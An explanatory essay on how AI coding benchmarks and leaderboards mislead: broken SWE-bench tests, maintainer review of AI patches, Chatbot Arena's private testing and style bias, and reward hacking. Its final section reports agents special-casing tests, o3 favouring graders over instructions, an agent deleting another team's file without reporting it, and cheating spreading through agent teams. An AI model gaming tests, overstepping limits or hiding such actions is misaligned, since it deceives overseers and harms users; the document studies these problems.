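*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 random tasks using Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task asks for a way to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply one. Another task has a test that requires a wrong answer. The project's developers had made an "is not one of" check behave like "is one of" and later corrected it, but the benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction.

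OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of all public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

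These figures mean that the best model must have passed many broken tasks. Its score of 80.3 percent is 587 tasks. By the lower count of flaws, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken ones. By the higher count, at least 105 did. Some of these passes may have been correct repairs that happened to match a strict test. Others were probably incomplete repairs, since in about 69 tasks, or 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers named weak tests as the main flaw more often than any other.

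According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which introduced a new model in August, still reported a score on Pro, though the model's developers had altered the test environment to hide those histories.

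Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published how many tasks were broken but not which ones. With a list, anyone could recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. He argues that every leaderboard should include an audit trail with this second score. Footnotes are a poor substitute for an audit trail. The launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both warned that models might have memorised some of the problems, but reported the scores anyway.

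Repairing faulty tasks is harder than finding them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a similar collection that developers use to train agents. The audit called a test too strict only if a specific alternative fix had failed it, and found such tests in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48 percent). AI models judged whether each alternative was reasonable, and in 128 cases the two model families still disagreed after debating. The researchers then tried to repair tasks by stating the missing requirement without revealing the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

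### Grading errors in both directions

Strict tests lower a score and lenient ones raise it, and the balance between them changes as models improve. Suppose a model really solves a share p of the tasks. The grader rejects a share r of correct patches and accepts a share a of wrong ones. The model's measured score will be

score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

If the grader rejects 20 percent of correct patches and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones, three models would score as follows:

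| Tasks really solved | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 73% |

The grader overstates the weakest model's score because most of that model's patches are wrong and lenient tests pass some of them. It understates the strongest model's score because most of that model's patches are right and the grader rejects some of them. The ranking stays the same, but every gap between scores shrinks by 30 percent. The unchanged ranking supports people who defend benchmarks for their rankings rather than their scores.

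The ranking is reliable only if the grader makes the same errors with every model, and contamination can make those errors differ. Suppose one model really solves 70 percent of the tasks and saw none of them in training, so it scores 59 percent. A rival really solves 65 percent but has memorized many of the function names that strict tests require, so the grader rejects only 5 percent of its correct patches. The rival scores 65 percent and ranks higher.

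### What maintainers would accept

Even a grader without these errors would check only what the tests cover. A maintainer, who decides which changes a project accepts, also cares whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and colleagues at METR measured the difference. They recruited four active maintainers from three projects in Verified (scikit-learn, the testing tool pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx) to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 tasks.

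The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written the patch, and asked them to ignore missing tests. This favoured the AI patches because nobody had asked the agents to write tests.

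Reviewers disagree about good code, so METR needed to know how often the maintainers would reject acceptable work. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34 percent of the tasks, METR counted that as 50 percent.

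After this adjustment, the models' scores from the automated tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply the following averages across the five models:

| Standard | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passes the automated tests | 58% |
| Maintainer would accept it | 23% |
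| Maintainer would accept it, adjusted for the human patches | 33% |

After the adjustment, a little over half of the patches that passed the tests would also have satisfied a maintainer. The adjustment is uncertain because 47 patches are too few to estimate the human acceptance rate precisely. That rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80 percent, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, but a gap remains across that whole range. The gap also appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

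Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from untidy code to breaking something else or not fixing the problem at all. The last two matter most to Ganhotra's director, because the tests should have caught them. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker in that area than the Anthropic models.

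Maintainers' fussiness about details can't explain most of the gap. To check this, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 percent of the human patches met that standard, but the AI patches still scored roughly half as well as they had on the automated tests.

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct solutions. METR checked 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where a maintainer would have accepted a patch that failed. Because the sample was small and not random, the true rate of such issues could be close to 20 percent. The two groups also applied different standards, since OpenAI's engineers judged whether a correct solution could fail the tests, while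 the maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge, which takes more than correctness.

### The trend and the limits of the study

A buyer could subtract a constant gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rate, but a growing gap would mean that scores were improving faster than the work. METR found some sign that the gap was growing. Scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. When METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the scores. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak, and the study gives little reason to think that the gap was growing or shrinking.

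The same data show how much the choice of grader affects METR's time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the automated tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because few tasks in Verified take longer than an hour.

METR doesn't take the gap as a limit on what AI agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. Many of the complaints about style might disappear if someone told the agent what the project expects. The review also differed from real life in that the issues were old, the usual automated checks were missing, and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that the project had merged. Such recognition would raise the human acceptance rate and make the AI patches look worse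 by comparison.

A larger limitation is the age of the models, the newest of which came out in September 2025. Current models are far more capable, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026. A repeat should let each agent respond to one round of a maintainer's comments, since that is how people would use it, and should count the maintainers' time. If most of the rejected patches became acceptable, that would suggest the original gap was due to the lack of feedback. If agents fixed the style but still left bugs, the director would have more reason to worry.

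### Harder tests and stricter graders

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 had no SWE-bench score of any kind. It reported scores on three other public coding benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode. SWE-bench's own team has also turned to a new benchmark, ProgramBench, which it released in May and which requires models to write whole programs from scratch.

DeepSWE, from the data company Datacurve, uses new tasks instead of old pull requests. AI Engineer's account of a talk by Datacurve's James Shi describes 113 tasks that the company commissioned, typically one per project. Nobody had published the solutions, so models couldn't have learned them or found them in a project's history. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* adds that the reference solutions average 668 new lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro, although the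 instructions are less than half as long.

The grader also seems to be better. ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026) reports that the grader accepted 0.3 percent of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1 percent of correct ones, much lower rates than Datacurve found for Pro. Datacurve was checking its own product, with an AI model as the judge and 30 tasks from each benchmark, so an outside audit would be useful.

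DeepSWE separated the leading models well in May, when GPT-5.5 scored 70 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 56 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54. By September, four of the six models in OpenAI's table scored between 72.7 and 74.1 percent on a revised version. If that version still had 113 tasks, fewer than two tasks separated first place from fourth. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were 0.3 points apart on DeepSWE, but on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, Astra scored 57.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1. DeepSWE's new tasks and careful grader had dealt with the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench, but by September its scores no longer clearly separated the best models.

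FrontierCode comes closest to answering METR's question. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what a patch would need before they would merge it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks. A patch scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential, and otherwise earns points for quality.

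An AI model can adapt the tests to the names a patch uses, so that a patch doesn't fail just for lacking a name like `get_annotation`. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't check the fix. Other criteria cover how much of the project a patch changes and how readable the code is.

Such a grader can catch flaws that ordinary tests miss. In one task, the model had to write a single function through which a program would print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same message either way, so an ordinary test would pass the patch. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of this warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject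 the patch.

Opus 4.8 had the highest scores when the benchmark came out in June 2026, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. These figures aren't comparable with METR's because Cognition deliberately chose difficult tasks, the scores include points for quality, and an AI model applies many of the criteria. But they do show that models much stronger than those METR tested still failed to meet maintainers' written standards on hard tasks. *SWE-Gate* (2026), which turns maintainers' review comments into separate tests, similarly found that many patches that resolved the issue still failed those tests.

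By September, three models scored between 53.3 and 53.5 percent on the 100 hardest tasks in a revised FrontierCode. OpenAI had given one of them, Astra, extra instructions to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code". Engineers could give an agent the same instructions, and METR expected better prompting to solve many of the problems it saw. OpenAI didn't publish a score without the instructions, so their effect is unknown. Cognition has since replaced that version as well, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the public leaderboard now shows version 2.0.

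## Whether competing for leaderboard rank produces better models

Coding benchmarks check a model's answer against a fixed standard, such as tests or a maintainer's written requirements. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer before learning which models they were. Researchers from Berkeley and other universities launched the site in May 2023. Later renamed LMArena and then Arena, it now reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. Willison observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people judge billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

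Visitors ask new questions every day, so companies can't simply train their models on a fixed set of answers. But a high rank could mislead if a company learned to win votes without improving its model, or published only the highest of several scores that differed by chance.

### Turning votes into ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because a model that mostly faced weak opponents would look better than it was. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

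P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Arena computes the ratings that best fit all the votes.

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of votes won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

Suppose model A wins 64 percent of votes against model B, and B wins 64 percent against model C. Each gap is 100 points, so A should win 76 percent of votes against C even if voters have never compared the two. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair. The table also shows that a small lead means little to a user, since a model 20 points ahead still loses 47 of every 100 votes to the model behind it.

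### Private tests before release

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines which companies used these tests and what they gained. It draws on 2 million battles, Arena's term for its comparisons, and covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. They started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

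Arena's public records leave out private models. To find them, the researchers had a script collect 5,864 battles from January to March 2025 and ask each model who it was. Meta had 27 private models in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 over the whole period. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that work with images. The researchers found none from university labs. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker.

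Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that favoured a few providers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* counters that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the system had room for. It says large labs tested more because they build more models, and that LMArena helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

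The researchers reply that Cohere had never used private variants before this study, and learned only when it asked the organisers in November 2024 that others were using them. LMArena also promised in its response that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not. The study shows that providers used private testing very unequally and that some didn't know about it, but it doesn't show that LMArena turned anyone away.

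### The luck in the best of several scores

A company that tests several variants can release the one with the highest score and leave the others unpublished. Suppose all the variants are equally good, and chance alone makes their scores vary around the true rating with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best score will then be too high by an average of

20 × e(n)

where e(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

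| Variants tested | e(n) | Points too high | Apparent win rate against an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 17 | 52% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31 | 54% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 40 | 56% |

Without improving anything, the company has made its model appear 40 points better than an identical model that a rival tested once. Most of the benefit comes from the first few tests. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of three private variants at a time, which would still leave a 17-point advantage.

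"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports tests on the real leaderboard. In March 2025, researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

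LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points and the gap was 17. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores gains from that noise. With margins of that size, testing two identical copies would raise its published score by about 6 points on average.

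LMArena's stronger objection is about the size of the effect. The study first reported that private testing could add 100 points or more. LMArena pointed out that this figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores, so it didn't describe the Arena. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

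A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. When a model faces evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well known, the standard error of its own rating is about 347 divided by the square root of its number of votes.

| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | +31 | +40 | +45 |
| 1,000 | 11 | +17 | +22 | +25 |
| 3,000 | 6 | +10 | +13 | +14 |

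The bottom-right figure is close to LMArena's 11 points. Chance alone would produce a spread of 20 points only if each variant had about 300 votes. In the study's revised text, the gain from 20 variants is about 50 points. That would require a spread of 27 points, which is more than chance would produce in a test with thousands of votes.

Variants usually differ in quality as well as luck, however, which widens the spread of scores. If real differences made up half the variance, half of the winner's lead would be real, as in the earlier P = V + E example. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model and that any large gain must come from a better one, but by "better" it means better at winning votes. A rival with an equally good model that tests only one variant also misses the chance to find a more popular one.

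### Access to votes and prompts

Private tests also give companies data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9 percent with one variant to 19.4 percent with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34 percent of battles, while the startup Reka's highest share was 3.3 percent.

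LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed the study's claim that open models had only 8.8 percent of the battles, and put their share at 40.9 percent. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the study's 8.8 percent covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the study's own total to 38.6 percent.

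To test how useful the data is, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different amounts of it. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a knowledge test.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
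| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. If human voters had agreed with GPT-4o, the increase would have equaled about 200 rating points. LMArena objected that the experiment can't show a gain on the Arena itself because no human voted in it. The researchers rely on a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings, but that correlation comes from models already on the leaderboard and could weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts.

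Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains don't carry over to other work. This is only partly convincing, because MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and training on real conversations could make a model more helpful in conversation without teaching it more facts. The experiment shows that the data helps with Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show whether users elsewhere would notice an improvement.

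Arena prompts also repeat, even though the test has no fixed questions. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. Training on one month's prompts can therefore help a model win votes the next month.

The study's last criticism concerns the removal of models from the leaderboard. LMArena had officially retired 47 models, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models were almost absent from new battles. This affected 80 percent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of open ones. Meanwhile, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but was removed early would keep a rating based mostly on English questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through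 changed the order of the others. The researchers chose the win rates in that simulation, so it shows that removals can distort a ranking but not how much they distorted LMArena's.

### The Llama 4 that Meta ranked and the one it released

Huang and Palazzolo reported in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, LMArena ranked a version of Llama 4 Maverick as the best open-source model. But Meta had tuned that version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", for conversation, and developers could not download it.

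LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving an unreleased version of Meta's Maverick model. According to The Decoder (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the version that Meta had released, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AiNews lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models that beat it.

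LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta said it experiments with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid testing a customised model, and that Meta had labelled it experimental. But Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*).

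This episode shows that a company can tune a model to win votes and then release a different one. Meta evidently didn't consider the vote-winning version the right one for developers. The episode is poor evidence about lucky selection, because the two versions really were different models.

### Votes for longer answers

Emoticons and formatting matter because voters respond to them. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the Arena's organisers measured this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

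P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + g × z) / 400))

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length, then scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the total makes a 20-word difference count for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words than between answers of 520 and 500. The number g is the advantage, in rating points, that a model gets when z is 1. The method estimates g and the ratings together from the votes.

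On the rating scale, the estimate for length comes to about 43 points. Lists, headings and bold text were worth only 3 to 5 points each. If two models are equally good but one usually writes answers that are longer by one standard deviation, it should win about 56 percent of the votes. The ordinary ranking would put it 43 points ahead. With style control, the formula credits those points to length and rates the models equally. In August 2024 this moved some models a long way:

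| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The adjustment can overcorrect. A longer answer may be better because it explains each step, and the formula doesn't distinguish useful explanation from padding. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

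Arena's corrections can also miss biases. In later work on tone, Arena found that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. After it controlled for tone and emojis as well, the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 Arena corrected for two more biases in one type of battle. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena can correct for such biases only after it has found them, and a model trained on votes may learn others first.

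Voters can also prefer an answer that is wrong. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. But Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated from LMArena data that improvements in model intelligence accounted for 61 percent of the average user's gain from better models, and 71 percent for coding. Competing for votes therefore probably rewards better models, especially on technical questions, but it also rewards style.

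### What Arena changed

In May 2025, four weeks after the study came out, LMArena (2025) revised its policy. It said all providers could test several variants, and promised a public list of retired models. It would also mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A company that tested ten variants with 1,000 votes each could still gain 17 points from luck, with no warning on its score.

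Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. This is a better rule, though the current policy doesn't say how many votes are enough. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out the rules as they stood in October 2026, compares with the study's five recommendations as follows:

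| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives the scores of unreleased variants only to the company |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, with no stated limit |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty the most | Usually equal chances for all public models, with adjustments |
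| List every model removed | A public list |

In response to the Llama 4 episode, Arena also requires companies that let its users try a model before general release to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can retest it.

The leaderboard also now shows more of the uncertainty in its rankings. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 it began giving more weight to battles between models that appear less often, which also widened the confidence intervals. Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks alongside its position. The range shows when two models are effectively tied, but it doesn't account for a company choosing the best of many variants.

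Arena has become less open with its data than it promised. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena said it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July. Arena's current policy is to release "a fraction of the data". It still gives companies conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models. The Ladder, by contrast, limits what competitors can learn from each attempt.

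Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents based on what happens during their work, such as whether users download the files or ask for another attempt. These measures are also proxies, with their own problems. The score for following corrections at first counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and an agent that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September.

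Singh and colleagues kept their main conclusions after LMArena's reply, and repeated their findings on private testing, data access and removals in their presentation at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

### How researchers use the ranking

A distorted leaderboard rank would do less harm if experts ignored it. *The Trust Paradox*, the 2026 interview study of eight computer science researchers, found that five had known little or nothing about such leaderboards. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted. One estimated that recommendations accounted for 90 percent of their choices.

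All eight interviewees preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. Researchers in language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked models, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none. When asked what was missing, seven of the eight wanted to see what each model costs, which would help a buyer more than a few extra rating points.

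*The Trust Paradox* recruited participants mainly from one university and by word of mouth, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere. Advice from colleagues isn't independent of the leaderboard, since a colleague may have tried a model because it ranked first. The interviews also leave out investors and journalists, who have less opportunity to test a model on their own work.

### Disclosures that would settle the dispute

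Arena could show how much luck private testing adds without naming any unreleased model. For each model on the leaderboard, it would publish the number of variants the company tested, each variant's score and number of votes, and two ratings for the listed model, one from votes cast before its release and one from votes cast after. Arena can already separate votes by date, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

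If a company picked a variant that scored well by chance, its rating should fall when new voters judge the same model. With 3,000 votes before release and 3,000 after, chance would typically move one model's rating by about 9 points, but averaging over 20 models would cut this to 2. An average fall of about 10 points would support LMArena's estimate, while a fall of 30 or more among models with many variants would support the critics. Models that companies tested only once would serve as a comparison, because their ratings should fall only if the voters or the questions had changed.

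Ratings might also hold steady even though the variants' scores had varied widely. Companies would then have been finding versions that people really prefer, but those versions might not be more useful. To find out, a company could give outside evaluators both the variant it released and one that voters had liked less. The evaluators would check facts, run code and compare the results at equal length. Competing for votes would have produced a better model if the released variant made fewer mistakes. If it was only longer and more cheerful, the company would have done better to choose its model some other way.

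## AI agents that raise the score without doing the task

When Meta tuned a model for Chatbot Arena, people decided how to win votes, but an AI agent can also find its own way to a higher score. For example, a coding agent that is asked to make a program pass its tests, but can't find the fault, might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The program then passes the tests but still fails for its users. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score without accomplishing the intended task. It is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, with the measured system as the adversary.

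### How training can reward the wrong thing

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely. If an attempt scored well only because it exploited a weak grader, training reinforces that behavior too. Rogero (2026) calls this "almost tautologically true" in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.

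In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured a milder form of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far a developer can optimise a model's answers for a reward model's score before people like them less. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They used a small model's score as the proxy and treated the large model's score as the true measure of quality.

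One way to optimise is to have a language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the chosen ones drift from what the model would ordinarily write. The researchers measured this drift as a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

d = √( ln n − (n − 1) / n )

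They found that the true score follows

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation counts against it. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The proxy score keeps rising, roughly in line with d. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and a proxy score equal to d, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | Proxy score | True score |
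|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

A developer who watched only the proxy would choose from 60,000 answers and end up with a worse one than if they had chosen from 10. The values of α and β here are invented, but real curves have this shape. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, then tested it up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula becomes ln d, so quality falls more gradually after the peak.

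Luck alone can't produce this curve, in which the true score peaks and then falls. In the earlier example of teams, where the errors followed a bell curve, a higher score always meant a higher expected value. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak. A larger language model made little difference to the gap between the proxy score and the true score.

The same curve appears when a language model is trained directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount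 of preference data but yielded no clean law for it, so a developer can't use them to work out how much more data would postpone the peak.

The 2022 models only wrote answers. Agents can also run programs, read files and search the web, which gives training many more shortcuts to reinforce. The Reward Hacking Benchmark was released in May 2026. According to Noqta, DeepSeek-V3 exploited about 0.6 percent of its tasks, while R1-Zero, a sibling model with heavy reinforcement training, exploited 13.9 percent. The two models differ in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Rogero also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research which found that OpenAI's o3 favoured the grader over human instructions when the two conflicted, and did so more as training went on.

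### Cheating rates in 25 scenarios

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, the task is to free up space in a shared store of build files. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent did free the space, so cheating here includes getting the requested result in a way that harms others, as well as fooling a grader.

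| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since Opus 5.5's interval, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though nothing suggests that this affected the results.

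Capability doesn't explain well how often models cheat. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the newer model cheated about an eighth as often. Rogero finds that some studies report more cheating from stronger models and one reports less. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no clear trend in its own cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that training details matter more. All five models in that analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

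### One accepted cheat in a team

Most of these tests involve one agent at a time, while companies increasingly run agents in teams that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of this arrangement in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The experiments used six commercial models, but about four-fifths of the agents ran on one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna.

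Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. Agents working alone still passed the faulty test by special-casing it 7 percent of the time.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's last submission. When code passed the visible tests, software marked it as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

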